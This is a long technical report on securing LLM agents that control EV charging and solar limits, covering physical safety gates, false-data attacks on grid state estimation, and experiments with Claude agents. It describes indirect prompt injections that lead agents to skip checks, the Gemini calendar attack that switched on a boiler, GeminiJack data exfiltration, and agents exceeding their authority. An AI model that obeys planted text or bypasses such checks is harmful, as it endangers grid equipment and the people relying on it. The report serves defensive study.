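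A ramp limit restricts how fast power may change, and a site can apply it without information about its neighbours. At 10 kW per minute, each depot would take six minutes to reach full power. Ramp limits would also help with the early home-charging policies that Purnananda and colleagues describe, some of which swung from charging at 7 kW to discharging at 7 kW from one five-minute step to the next. Alshiekh and colleagues show that a shield can enforce timing rules of this type, such as requiring a valve to stay open for at least three seconds after it opens.

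Delays and ramp limits give the grid time to respond, but the full 60 MW still arrives. An aggregate cap would prevent this, but the thousand fleets need an average of 55 MW to charge in eight hours, so a cap of 40 MW would give each van 32 kWh instead of 44.

Undercharging needs a different remedy, because the controller must sometimes start charging that the agent never requested. *More Enforceable Security Policies* analyses monitors that can insert actions as well as block them. At the depot, a separate controller could hold a minimum energy for each van and take over when there is only just enough time left to deliver it. If $E$ is the energy that the fleet still lacks and $T$ is the time until departure, the controller must act before

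$$E = 60\,\text{kW} \times T.$$

Delivering 440 kWh takes 7 hours and 20 minutes, so if the agent had delivered nothing, the controller would step in 40 minutes after the vans plugged in. The false request for 5 kWh would no longer leave the vans undercharged, as long as the attacker could not also change the controller's minimum.

This guarantee leaves the agent little freedom to wait for cheaper electricity, and it overrides requests from drivers who really need only 5 kWh. Guaranteeing a lower minimum of 20 kWh per van takes 3 hours and 20 minutes, which leaves more than half the night flexible but may not cover a full day's deliveries.

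The guarantee could also create the synchronised load that the other measures are meant to prevent. If a thousand depots used the same minimum and their vans returned at the same time, all the controllers would take over at once. Each would need its own random delay, and would have to act up to ten minutes earlier to leave time for it.

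## Testing the physical check when its data are false

Rafy states that TwinGridShield's guarantee does not cover cases where measurements are incorrect. The agent usually relies on the same measurements and network records as the gate, so one false reading can cause errors in both.

In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Qianxue Xia of the University of Arkansas uses the term "shared-evidence failure" for cases where the gate approves a command that breaks a physical limit because the readings or records behind its prediction are wrong. The agent and the gate agree only because they rely on the same false data about the grid. Xia designed a gate that gets some of its evidence from other sources, attacked it in simulation, and then had language models propose the commands.

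A second language model that reviews the agent's proposals doesn't solve this problem if it reads the same data, and models often share mistakes anyway. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had panels of language models judge which of two answers was better, and measured how often the judges made the same mistakes. With $n$ judges and an average correlation $\bar\rho$ between their errors, a panel carries about as much statistical information as

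$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent judges. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.206 are worth about 3.5. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI made fewer errors but shared more of them, with a correlation of 0.56, so the three are worth about 1.4. These judges compared written answers instead of grid commands, and the formula doesn't predict how often a majority will be right.

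### Why false readings can pass a bad-data test

Operators can't measure every voltage and flow, so they calculate a state estimate from the readings they have. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, describe the standard method with a linear equation:

$$z = Hx + e.$$

Here $z$ lists the meter readings, $x$ is the unknown state of the network and $e$ lists the meters' errors. The matrix $H$, derived from the network's layout and electrical properties, gives the readings that each possible state would produce. The estimator chooses the state $\hat x$ that best fits the readings, giving more weight to more accurate meters.

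A bad-data test then checks the residuals, $z - H\hat x$, which are the differences between the actual readings and those calculated from the estimate. A broken meter's reading is usually inconsistent with the others, so it produces a large residual and triggers an alarm.

The test looks for disagreement, so it cannot detect false readings that agree with each other and with the network model. If the false readings differ from the true ones by $Hc$ for some shift $c$, the estimator receives

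$$z + Hc = H(x + c) + e.$$

The same meters would give exactly these readings if the true state were $x + c$. The estimate therefore moves by $c$, the residuals stay the same, and no alarm goes off.

Such an attack is difficult. Liu and colleagues point out that the attacker must know the network's current layout, which changes often and which power companies normally keep inside their control centres. The attacker must also be able to alter the right meters, although in a simulated 300-node network ten of the 1,122 meters were usually enough to falsify one chosen quantity. Experienced operators might notice a problem, but an automatic gate can rely only on its tests.

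Local networks are more exposed because they have few meters. Utilities fill the gaps with forecasts of customers' demand, and Xia assumes a typical forecast error of 30%. Suppose a substation meter shows 100 kW flowing to a street where chargers draw 60 kW and homes draw the forecast 40 kW. If the chargers falsely report 48 kW, the estimator can attribute 52 kW to the homes. The data pass the test because 52 kW is only 30% above the forecast. The estimate has the right total but puts 12 kW in the wrong place, which matters because the voltage along a cable depends on where the load is.

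In Xia's simulated network, the estimator relied heavily on the data that solar systems reported about themselves. When a solar system's reported power changed, the residual for that reading typically moved by only 1% of the change.

### A gate that takes its own readings

Xia's experiments concern solar export. Panels sending power back along a cable raise the voltage at their end, whereas charging lowers it. The operator may therefore limit a group of panels at midday, and the agent handles requests to relax that limit. A request is safe if granting it would keep every voltage in the network within 5% of nominal.

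An ordinary gate adds the rise it predicts to the estimated voltage. Xia's gate, which the paper calls evidence-independent verification, starts from smart meters at customers' premises. Their readings reach the utility through a separate channel from the solar data. At each meter $j$, the gate checks that

$$y_j + \Delta\hat v_j \le V_{\max} + \tau,$$

where $y_j$ is the reading, $\Delta\hat v_j$ is the predicted rise at that point, $V_{\max}$ is the upper limit and $\tau$ is a tolerance, set to zero in the main experiment.

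Suppose the true voltage is 250 V on a 240 V supply with an upper limit of 252 V. False solar data have lowered the estimate to 247 V, and the request would add 4 V. The ordinary gate calculates 247 + 4 = 251 V and approves the request. The independent meter reads 249.5 V, so the new gate calculates 253.5 V and rejects it. If the request had gone through, the true voltage would have reached 254 V.

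The meter in this example reads half a volt too low, and the gate still makes the right decision. In general, let $e_j$ be the meter's error and $\eta_j$ the largest possible error in the predicted rise. If the gate approves a request, the final voltage $v_j^+$ satisfies

$$v_j^+ \le (y_j - e_j) + (\Delta\hat v_j + \eta_j) \le V_{\max} + \tau - e_j + \eta_j.$$

The corrupted voltage estimate does not appear in this bound, so any violation at a metered point can be no larger than the meter and prediction errors allow. The bound does not cover points where the gate reads no meter, so it matters which meters the gate reads.

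The gate reads up to four meters, at the points where it predicts the largest voltage rise. An attacker who controls the solar data could make the highest voltages appear elsewhere, but has much less influence over the predicted rise, which depends mainly on the request and the network records. For the same reason, the gate calculates the rise from the limits the operator has set, not from the output the panels report.

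The gate can also try part of the action first. It applies a quarter or half of the request, reads the meters again, and compares the change in the readings with the change it predicted. A large difference means the network model is wrong, so the gate rejects the request and refers it to a person. A meter that always reads half a volt low doesn't affect the comparison, because the error is the same in both readings and cancels out. The gate takes the larger step only if there is room for a rise 1.5 times as large as predicted.

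### Results with false solar data

Xia tested the gates on a standard 123-node feeder with 26 solar systems totaling 8.13 MW. One simulation served as the true grid. The gates could use only its readings and a separate network model built from the operator's records. The 1,654 requests were deliberately difficult, with true final voltages between 4% and 6.5% above nominal.

In the main attack, the attacker controls all the data from the solar systems' cloud service and knows the network model, but cannot alter the substation or smart-meter readings. The table compares the results of this attack with those for wrong phase labels, a record-keeping error explained in the next part.

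| Gate | Unsafe requests approved, false solar data | Unsafe requests approved, wrong phase labels | Safe requests rejected, accurate data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gate with bad-data tests | 95% | 42% | 3% |
| Ordinary gate with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 13% | 51% |
| Ordinary gate with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 0% | 100% |
| New calculation from fresh solar-cloud readings | 82% | 29% | 18% |
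| Comparison of smart meters with the estimate | 58% | 40% | 4% |
| New calculation from smart meters | 3% | 28% | 21% |
| Trial step alone | 94% | 21% | 3% |
| New calculation and trial step together | 3% | 12% | 22% |

With accurate data, the ordinary gate approved only 3% of unsafe requests. Under attack, it approved 95%, while the full new gate approved 3.1%. The attack typically raised the main bad-data statistic by 0.9, far less than the rise of about 30 needed to trigger the alarm. Of the 35 unsafe requests that would have exceeded the limit by more than 0.5%, the ordinary gate approved 83% and the new gate approved none.

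These rates come from 147 unsafe requests, while the full set of 1,654 requests covers every type of attack and error. The new gate's rate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.3% to 7.3%, but chance can't explain the difference between the two gates.

A safety margin helped only when it also blocked a large share of the safe requests. The 1% margin blocked all of them because Xia had placed every safe request within 1% of the limit, so it would block a smaller share in ordinary operation. Asking the solar cloud for new readings barely helped, since the attacker could send the same false values again. Comparing the smart meters' readings with the estimate missed many attacks because the false shift could be smaller than a meter's normal error.

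Xia also tried adding the four smart-meter readings to the state estimator. With each gate tuned to reject about 10% of safe requests, the estimator approved 32% of unsafe ones, compared with 8% for the direct calculation. Because the estimator combines all its inputs, including the false ones, the four good readings typically removed only 16% of the error. Giving all solar data much less weight reduced the unsafe approval rate to about 10%, but an operator would have to know beforehand which data to distrust. If the attacker controlled only the data of the solar systems making the request, the estimator with this lower weighting did better than the direct calculation.

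When the attacks were designed for each gate, the new gate approved 20% of unsafe requests and the estimator with added meters approved 78%.

One person built the gate, the attacks and the simulated grid. Every request near the limit came from the part of the feeder behind a single voltage regulator, and the simulation covers single moments rather than changes over a day. The result is good evidence that an ordinary gate can fail this way, but a utility would need to run tests on its own network before relying on the 3.1% figure.

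### Wrong phase labels

Local networks commonly have three live conductors, called phases, and a home or small solar system often connects to just one. If the records list the wrong phase, the gate predicts the voltage rise on the wrong conductor. Smart meters don't fully solve this, because the utility looks up each meter's phase in the same records.

Such errors can occur without an attacker. *Micro-Synchrophasors for Power Distribution Monitoring, a Technology Review* (2016) explains that crews may switch phases during repairs and maintenance, and that utilities don't always track the changes. *Unbalanced Multi-Phase Distribution Grid Topology Estimation and Bus Phase Identification* (2018) reports that up to 10% of phase labels are incorrect or unknown in some networks.

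In Xia's tests, wrong phase labels led the ordinary gate to approve 42% of unsafe requests. The new calculation from smart-meter data reduced this to 28%, and adding the trial step reduced it to 12%. The trial step helps because it measures how the network responds.

The gate missed some errors because a small step changes the voltage only slightly. If the full request would raise a 240 V supply by 2 V, a quarter-size step would raise it by 0.5 V. In Xia's model, random error in the difference between two smart-meter readings is typically about 0.34 V, so when the readings show no rise, the gate can't easily tell whether the voltage stayed the same or the error hid a rise. Most of the remaining unsafe approvals followed a quarter-size step. In 27% of them, none of the selected meters was where the voltage exceeded the limit.

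The full gate also rejected 30% of the safe requests in these cases. Xia considers those rejections correct because the network model was wrong and a person needed to look at it. The same gate reduced unsafe approvals from 24% to 10% when the records understated a cable's impedance, and from 12% to 3% when a solar inverter's voltage control was off but the records listed it as on.

Bad-data tests caught larger mistakes, such as a switch recorded in the wrong position. The ordinary gate then rejected every safe request and would have kept rejecting them until someone corrected the records.

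### What false rejections cost

The full gate rejected 22% of safe requests even when the data were accurate apart from ordinary meter error. That error explains most of the rejections. For example, if the true voltage is 247.5 V, a request that would raise it by 4 V is safe, because the result of 251.5 V is just under the 252 V limit. But if the meter reads 0.7 V too high, a typical error in the simulation, the gate calculates 252.2 V and rejects the request.

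The rate of wrongful rejections falls quickly with distance from the limit. The smart-meter calculation alone rejected 56% of the safe requests within 0.25% of the limit, but 1% of those between 0.75% and 1% below it. If an operator received 100 safe requests a day and ten were as close to the limit as those in the test, the gate would wrongly reject about two.

Reading more meters makes the gate safer but increases false rejections, since each reading is another chance for an error to cross the limit. With one meter, the full gate approved 19% of unsafe requests under attack and rejected 11% of safe ones. With 16 meters, it approved 0.2% and rejected 37%. More accurate meters improve both rates. When the meters' fixed error was cut from 0.5% to 0.1%, the smart-meter calculation's false rejections fell from 36% to 9% and its unsafe approvals from 4.0% to 1.4%.

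False rejections also affect whether people keep using a safeguard. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) says that people switch off equipment monitoring because of nuisance alarms. The paper's monitor protects agents that schedule machine maintenance, and the operator sets the average share of harmless readings it refers to a person. With a target of 5%, it referred 2.7% in a test on engine data.

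ConfGuard needs no extra meters because it compares each prediction with the machine's own history. A machine's remaining life cannot go up, and it can fall by at most one cycle for each cycle of use. A depot could apply a similar rule to batteries. An 11 kW charger can add at most 11 kWh in an hour, so a van whose reported energy rises by 20 kWh in that time must be sending a wrong value. The rule would not catch a van that reported a false level from the moment it plugged in.

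*GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) checks the figures that forecasting, estimation and control agents send each other against measurements and a grid model. In simulation, it kept every voltage within its limits on the test days, but it curtailed 8.9% more renewable power than a controller given the true state. It also missed most out-of-date messages whose contents were consistent with each other. It addresses mistakes that agents make when the measurements are accurate, so it complements but could not replace a gate that seeks independent readings.

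A rejected solar request wastes some energy, while a rejected charging request can leave a van without enough charge for its route. Someone has to review each rejection in time. The check also takes time. Xia notes that requesting a smart-meter reading takes minutes. That delay is acceptable for overnight charging but too long for a sudden fault.

### What the Claude agents checked for themselves

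Xia next had three of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, handle the requests as agents. Each could run the state estimator, predict the effect of a request, read up to 12 smart meters and run one trial of up to half the request. It could then approve all or part of the request, reject it or refer it to a person. The tools labelled each figure with its source, but in the basic set-up the agents had no instruction to check one source against another.

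Xia tested 50 cases with accurate data, 50 with false solar data and 50 with wrong phase labels. The false-data cases used two attacks, one that hid the problem deeply and one that changed the estimate as little as possible. For comparison, Xia also tested a simple script that trusted the estimate. The table shows how many unsafe requests ended with a voltage above the limit.

| Decision-maker | False data, two attacks (58 trials) | False data with an injected note (29) | Wrong phase labels (23) | Wrong labels, rules in the prompt (23) | Wrong labels, enforced gate (23) |
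|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Trusting script | 58 | 29 | 13 | – | 2 |

The agents did much better than the ordinary gate, although Xia had expected them to fail in the same way. They read smart meters in 89% to 100% of cases without being told to. When the readings were higher than the estimate, they reduced the request, rejected it or referred it to a person. None of the 174 unsafe trials with false data and no note ended in a violation. However, those trials reused the same 29 requests, and the attackers did not adapt to the agents' checks.

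The injected note, an indirect prompt injection, appeared to come from the aggregator and stated that verification was not required. Haiku then approved two unsafe requests in full without reading any meters. Sonnet approved one after reading 12 meters, all of them at the solar systems making the request and none where the model predicted the largest rise. Opus made no unsafe approvals. The counts are too small to rank the models, but they show that a sentence in a data field can make an agent skip a check it usually makes.

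Putting Xia's checking rules in the prompt had no clear benefit. With false data, no agent approved an unsafe request in full, although one partial approval by Opus exceeded the limit by 0.04%. With wrong phase labels, violations fell for Haiku and rose for Sonnet and Opus, but chance could explain these changes. The unsafe approvals had passed the rules as written. A script that followed those rules exactly caused six violations in 23 cases, because rules simple enough for a prompt were cruder than the gate's statistical tests.

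Xia then applied the enforced gate to the decisions that the agents had made without it. Those decisions had caused eight violations, three after the note and five with wrong phase labels. The gate removed seven of them and added none. In the eighth, the voltage reached 5.24% above nominal, which exceeds the 5% limit. The agents had no information about the gate, so this comparison does not show whether they would have checked less carefully if they had been told that it would catch their mistakes.

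Because the agents were cautious, they released only 68% to 76% of the solar power requested in safe requests with accurate data, mostly because they approved part of a request. Adding the gate lowered that share by at most four percentage points. The trusting script released 96% with the gate in place, so the agents caused most of the loss. This comparison used 23 safe requests, so the larger experiment is stronger evidence about the gate's false rejections.

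The agents' own trial steps also pushed the voltage over the limit in 7 of the 1,027 cases with a trial step, though never by more than 0.07%. A trial step changes the real network even when it is meant to gather information, so an operator should let the gate set the step's size.

### Why making the check mandatory did not help

In a second trial, Xia gave Haiku and Sonnet the new gate as a tool. An agent could submit proposed power limits, and the tool ran the full check and issued a token if the limits passed. In the voluntary version, the grid carried out whatever the agent decided. In the mandatory version, the grid carried out an approval only if the agent had a token for exactly those limits.

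When using the tool was voluntary, Haiku called it in 93% of cases and Sonnet in all of them, although every false-data case included the note discouraging verification. Making the check mandatory raised Haiku's use to almost 100%, but the number of violations did not fall.

| Decision-maker | Violations in 164 unsafe trials, voluntary | Violations in 164 unsafe trials, mandatory | Share of safe solar power released, voluntary → mandatory |
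|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 10 | 12 | 77% → 72% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 11 | 14 | 81% → 79% |
| Script that never calls the tool | 72 | 0 | 97% → 0% |

The small increases could be due to chance. Forcing an agent to use the tool cannot prevent violations that the tool misses, and all but one of the agents' violations came from proposals that the tool had accepted. Most involved wrong phase labels after a quarter-size trial step.

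The two trials appear to conflict because they tested different changes. In the first, Xia compared the agents' improvised checks with a more thorough one, which removed most of the violations. In the second, both versions offered the thorough check, but only one required the agent to use it. The agents already used it when it was optional, so requiring it changed almost nothing.

The script that never called the tool caused 72 violations when the check was voluntary and none when it was mandatory, although under the mandatory check it released no power. An operator can't assume that every agent will call the tool as reliably as Haiku and Sonnet did. Enforcement protects against a future model, a different prompt or a more persuasive note that might lead an agent to skip the check. To reduce the remaining violations, the operator needs a better check or more accurate phase records.

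The violation rate with wrong phase labels was also much higher in the second study. With the gate enforced, the agents had one violation in 69 unsafe trials in the first study and 24 in 100 in the second. This may be because the agents in the first study had already screened each request themselves, using up to 12 meter readings and a trial step, while those in the second had only four readings and relied mainly on the tool. The second study also used new requests, which may have contributed. A script that submitted only proposals accepted by the tool had a similar rate of 10 in 50, so the increase was not specific to language models.

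Both trials used models from one company and tools that Xia designed. Labels showing the source of every figure may have prompted the agents to compare sources, and many real control systems might not provide such labels.

### When the danger is low voltage or overload

Charging lowers the voltage, so a gate for chargers would have to reverse the inequality. If $\Delta\hat v_j$ is the predicted change, now a negative number, the gate must check that

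$$y_j + \Delta\hat v_j \ge V_{\min} - \tau.$$

In the earlier feeder example, the ten-van depot has a 400 V supply and the British lower limit is 376 V. At 60 kW, the voltage at the depot is about 384.4 V, and raising the load to 110 kW would lower it by another 14 V. A gate with an accurate reading calculates 370.4 V and rejects the change. If false telemetry gives the present voltage as 395 V, an ordinary gate calculates 381 V and approves the change.

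The best meters would again be where the predicted change is largest, which is often near the end of a cable. *Smart Charging Impact Analysis using Clustering Methods and Real-world Distribution Feeders* (2025) projects the effects of EV charging on real feeders and finds voltage violations in three of them, mainly on the customers' side of the transformers. Smart meters on that side could provide suitable readings. The 3.1% and 22% from the solar experiment can't be carried over, though, because they depend on how close the requests were to the limit and how accurately the model predicted the change.

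An overload requires a different measurement, because a voltage reading doesn't directly show how much power a cable or transformer carries. The equivalent check adds the requested power $\Delta P$ to an independent reading $P$ of the present load:

$$P + \Delta P \le P_{\max}.$$

Suppose the depot has a site limit of 60 kW and draws 45 kW, but its charger data show only 25 kW. The agent then tries to start two more 11 kW chargers. A gate that uses the charger data predicts 47 kW and approves the request. A gate with its own meter at the grid connection predicts 67 kW and rejects it.

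A transformer that serves many customers is harder to check. Four well-placed meters can be enough to detect a voltage problem, but to calculate the total load from customers' meters, the gate needs a correct list of the customers on the transformer and a reading from each of them. Utility records of which transformer feeds each meter can be wrong, and *A Novel Power-Band based Data Segmentation Method for Enhancing Meter Phase* (2022) presents a way to identify the transformer. A meter on the transformer itself would avoid the problem by measuring the total load directly.

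The maximum load $P_{\max}$ is also a record, and a power meter can't show whether it is right. A short trial step wouldn't reveal a rating that was too high either. Starting two chargers for a few minutes shows how much power they draw, but a transformer can take hours to overheat, so the operator would also need a temperature sensor. With British chargers, the gate would also have to wait for the random start delay of up to ten minutes before taking its second reading. Otherwise it could measure no change in load and wrongly treat this as a failure of its network model.

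## Evidence from deployed systems and guidance from official bodies

Xia's gate and nearly every attack on an energy system described so far ran in simulation. Evidence from products on sale comes mostly from researchers who attacked home assistants, office software, chargers and solar equipment, and none of it involves an LLM agent that schedules vehicle charging.

### A calendar invitation that switched on a boiler

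Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked the version of Google's Gemini assistant that ordinary customers were using in early 2025. Gemini could read a user's email and calendar, and could control lights, thermostats and other appliances through Google Home. The researchers used only their own accounts and devices.

The attacker needs the victim's email address to send a meeting invitation with instructions in its title. Depending on the victim's settings, the meeting may appear in the calendar before the victim accepts it. The attack is an indirect prompt injection because it takes effect only when the victim asks Gemini about upcoming events and Gemini reads the title. In the demonstrations, Gemini then opened an apartment's windows, switched on a boiler and turned on the lights without the user asking for any of this.

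Google had already partly separated Gemini's components. A coordinating model assigns work to specialised agents, such as one for the calendar and one for home devices. Only the coordinator can start another agent, and each agent's working text stays private. But the coordinator has to read the calendar agent's output, which included the planted text. Peters-Gill and colleagues later found a similar weakness in groups of individually protected agents.

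The paper lists 14 attack scenarios, including deleting calendar events, leaking email and streaming video of the user. Some of these, such as a worm that spreads by email, are extensions that the researchers describe but don't demonstrate. The paper shows that a calendar entry could control devices in a real home, but the researchers don't report how many times they tried each attack or give a success rate.

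Nassi and colleagues also scored how likely each attack was, by averaging six factors from 0 (hard for the attacker) to 3 (easy). The factors are the equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge and preparation time that the attacker needs, and how much the victim has to do. The attacks on home devices scored

$$\frac{3+2+3+2+3+2}{6} = 2.5,$$

which counts as "very likely" on their scale. With five proposed defences in place, including user confirmation and stricter separation between agents, the score fell to

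$$\frac{1+1+3+0+0+2}{6} \approx 1.17.$$

This counts as "unlikely", and it lowered the risk rating from critical to medium for the windows and from high to low for the boiler. But the score is close to the boundary at 1.2. One more point on any factor would raise it to 1.33, which would move the windows up to high risk and the boiler to medium. The researchers gave the lower score because they judged that an attacker would need months of work and a cluster of powerful processors, but they did not test that judgement with an adaptive attack.

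On February 22, 2025, the researchers told Google about the attacks, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. It then required users to confirm many sensitive actions, including device control, and improved its handling of suspicious links and its detection of planted instructions. In its statement, Google called the attacks theoretical, although the researchers had recorded them working on its product. Google says it reran the original attacks and many variations, and that these tests confirmed the fixes. The paper reports no independent test of the fixes.

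Asking users to confirm an action works well when the action is out of place. Someone who has just asked about meetings is likely to refuse a request to open the windows. But users expect a charging agent to change charging times, so a driver asked to confirm a 3 am start might agree without knowing that the time came from a planted calendar entry.

Of these devices, the boiler is most like a car charger, because both can draw several kilowatts for hours. An attacker could probably reach a charger in the same way if the assistant had permission to control it. The home energy agent described earlier also reads Google Calendar to work out when the car must be ready. Sending the invitation to thousands of people would take little extra effort, but each attack would start only when its victim spoke to the assistant, so this version is poorly suited to switching on thousands of loads at once.

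### Injection flaws in workplace software

Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026), drawing on a report by the Center for Internet Security, describes a flaw called GeminiJack. It affected Gemini Enterprise, which lets employees search their company's documents, email and calendars. An attacker placed instructions in a shared document or calendar entry. When a search retrieved the entry, the instructions made the assistant send company data to an outside server. Google later separated the assistant from Vertex AI Search, another of its products.

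A charging company that used such an assistant to search its maintenance records could lose drivers' timetables or site plans this way, even if the assistant could not control any chargers.

Help Net Security also reports that in July 2025, a released update to Amazon Q, a programming assistant, included a prompt that told the agent to delete files and shut down cloud servers. Amazon issued a patch two days later. Because the prompt arrived as part of the software, a defence that only isolates tickets and documents would not have caught it. An operator would need to check updates before installing them and limit what the agent can delete or switch off.

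### Hacking chargers at a public contest

Pwn2Own Automotive is a contest that pays security researchers for demonstrating new flaws in cars and chargers. *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports that contestants earned $1,047,000 for 76 previously unknown flaws over three days in January. That total includes flaws in dashboard entertainment systems, but the table counts only the charger entries in the daily results that Childs published for the organisers.

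| Day | Attempts on chargers | Successful | Successful, but using at least one flaw already known or shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 14 | 11 | 5 |
| Two | 17 | 15 | 8 |
| Three | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 35 | 30 | 15 |

At Pwn2Own Automotive 2026, contestants broke into five of the six charger models they tried. They knew the targets beforehand and had time to prepare, so their success rate of 30 in 35 attacks can't be assumed for public chargers. But some teams found the same flaws, which suggests that some of the flaws were fairly easy to find. *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026 Day 2*, published by VicOne, a car-security company that co-hosted the event, attributes the successes more to common weaknesses than to rare or highly complex ones.

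Some teams also manipulated the signal between the charger and the car. On an ordinary alternating-current charger, this signal tells the car how much current it may draw. Childs reports that another team installed the video game Doom on a fast charger. This shows that an intruder could run software of their choice on it.

The largest single prize at Pwn2Own Automotive 2026, $60,000, went to an attack on a fast charger through its charging plug, according to SecurityWeek's *Infotainment, EV Charger Exploits Earn Hackers $1M at Pwn2Own Automotive 2026* (2026). Drivers need access to the plug, so an operator can't protect a public charger just by keeping it off the internet. Shortly after the event, heise online's *Pwn2Own Automotive Competition* noted that it was not yet publicly known whether the manufacturers had released patches.

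### Solar inverters and their cloud platforms

An inverter converts the output of solar panels into alternating current for the grid. Many owners monitor and control theirs through the manufacturer's cloud platform. Forescout (2025), a company that sells network-security products, found 46 new flaws in equipment and platforms from Sungrow, Growatt and SMA. An attacker could have used some of them to take over inverters, change their settings or read customers' data. Forescout says all three companies have fixed them.

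Forescout also reviewed 93 flaws that others had disclosed earlier and rated 80% of them high or critical. It found that only 15% affected inverters directly, while 38% were in monitoring devices and 25% in cloud systems. An LLM agent that sets solar limits would normally get its data from those monitoring and cloud systems.

Forescout estimates that an attacker who controlled less than 2% of Europe's solar capacity could force grid operators to disconnect customers, though this assumes the panels are producing at full power. An attacker with cloud access could also defeat an ordinary physics gate, as in Xia's main attack. Forescout's findings make it more plausible that such an attack could have worked, at least before the companies fixed their platforms.

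### From a hacked charger to an agent

An attacker who takes over one charger at the ten-van depot can overdraw or interrupt the supply to one van without using the agent. The agent matters because it could let the attacker affect the other nine chargers too.

One way is for the hacked charger to report false numbers. It could report that it is idle while drawing 11 kW, and the agent would then try to use power that isn't available. The other way is to plant an instruction in the fault reports that chargers send to the operator's management software, since some fields can contain free text. If the agent reads that text while checking which chargers work, the instruction becomes an indirect prompt injection. An agent that followed it could set all ten chargers to 11 kW, which would increase the load under the attacker's control from 11 to 110 kW.

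A separate 60 kW limit would still protect the cable. The operator could also convert fault reports into a fixed list of codes before the agent reads them, so the reports couldn't carry an instruction. That wouldn't prevent false meter readings. Guarding against those would require an independent meter at the grid connection.

Neither the contest nor Forescout's research included an LLM agent. Researchers have shown separately that attackers can take over chargers and that planted text can redirect agents. But a test of the whole attack path would have to show that the planted text gets through the management software to the agent and changes a command.

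### The lack of confirmed incidents

A brief search of news coverage found no confirmed prompt injection at a charging network, utility or aggregator. This is weak evidence that deployed agents are safe, partly because few seem to exist. The charging agents described earlier are prototypes, and *Unified by Design*, a Cornell Policy Review article about agents for the American grid, also describes agentic systems as relatively early in their development.

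An injection could also go unnoticed. If a planted instruction left ten vans undercharged, staff might blame the schedule, the drivers or a faulty charger. Geller (2026) reports in *Companies are failing to keep up with AI's sprawl* that three-quarters of organisations say they don't fully oversee what accounts belonging to agents and other AI tools do. The figure apparently comes from a survey by Netwrix, which sells security products, and covers organisations in general, but it suggests that many companies would struggle to trace a strange command to the text that caused it. A company that did trace it might tell only its insurer or a regulator.

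A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose $n$ sites run agents for a year, each suffers $\lambda$ injections on average, and a share $q$ of the injections becomes public. If the incidents are independent, the chance of no public report is

$$P(\text{no public report}) = e^{-n\lambda q}.$$

If ten sites average one injection each and one in five injections becomes public, the chance of no public reports is $e^{-2}$, or about 14%. With 1,000 sites and the same rates, it would be practically zero. A lack of reports will therefore become better evidence that injections are rare as more companies use agents, provided they keep good records and disclose what they find.

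### Events that resemble injection

Some news stories about AI and the grid describe problems other than prompt injection and jailbreaking. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) is about people who use AI to help them hack utilities, which may not use LLMs at all.

*AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) describes a test by Frenos, a security company. Frenos gave ten models information about industrial targets and had them make 2,520 attempts to write a complete attack plan. Three models succeeded in about 90% of attempts, while the best open-weight model from the United States succeeded in 5.2%. Nobody carried out the plans, and Frenos didn't name the models, so outsiders can't easily check the result.

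Agents can also exceed their authority when no attacker has misled them. Machine's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026) reports that researchers found 18,000 posts on a small German wiki from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and had been using the wiki to communicate with one another.

| Event | Source of the harmful action | Would a physics gate help? |
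|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Text that an attacker types or plants | Yes, if the command would break a physical limit |
| Hacking with AI assistance | A person using a model as a tool | Only if the intruder cannot bypass the gate |
| Agent exceeding its authority | The agent's own way of pursuing its task | Yes for unsafe power commands, no for misuse of a website |

An intruder with stolen equipment credentials could bypass the gate, so protecting those credentials remains necessary however well the agent resists hostile text.

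Simpler threats also remain. Machine compares the wiki story with two acts of physical sabotage on Germany's power infrastructure that occurred shortly before it, neither of which required an AI system.

### Advice from CISA and its partners

The most detailed official advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published on December 3, 2025. Operational technology means the systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The FBI, the National Security Agency, and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom also contributed. The guidance is voluntary.

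The guidance lists prompt injection among the security risks specific to AI. It also warns that AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions alone, and that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. Under this advice, a depot's LLM agent could propose a charging schedule but should not decide whether the cable can carry the load.

CISA and its partners divide industrial systems into levels. Levels 0 to 3 range from sensors and local controllers to supervision of a whole site, and levels 4 and 5 are business networks. The agencies say that LLMs typically work in the business levels, sometimes using data exported from the equipment, while simpler predictive models work closer to the machines. This fits the view that few LLM agents control energy equipment yet, but the agencies don't give a count.

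A charging agent would cross that division between business and equipment systems, because it reads bookings and tickets and its schedule changes the power of chargers. The agencies prefer to send data out of the control network without giving the AI system permanent access back into it. At the depot, the management software could export meter readings to the agent, and a separate controller could collect the agent's proposed schedule, check it and apply it.

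The guidance also advises operators to limit AI control of equipment when no person is involved. An eight-hour schedule with 15-minute slots for ten chargers contains 320 power values, too many for anyone to usefully approve one at a time. A manager could instead approve one schedule each night, along with the energy each van will receive, while ordinary software enforces the 60 kW limit.

Several other recommendations address problems found in the tests:

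- keep a way to return to manual control or conventional automation if the AI fails;
- train staff to check AI output against other sensors, such as voltage readings;
- record the AI's actions under an identity separate from any person or ordinary machine;
- ask suppliers which AI features their equipment contains, and keep the ability to switch them off.

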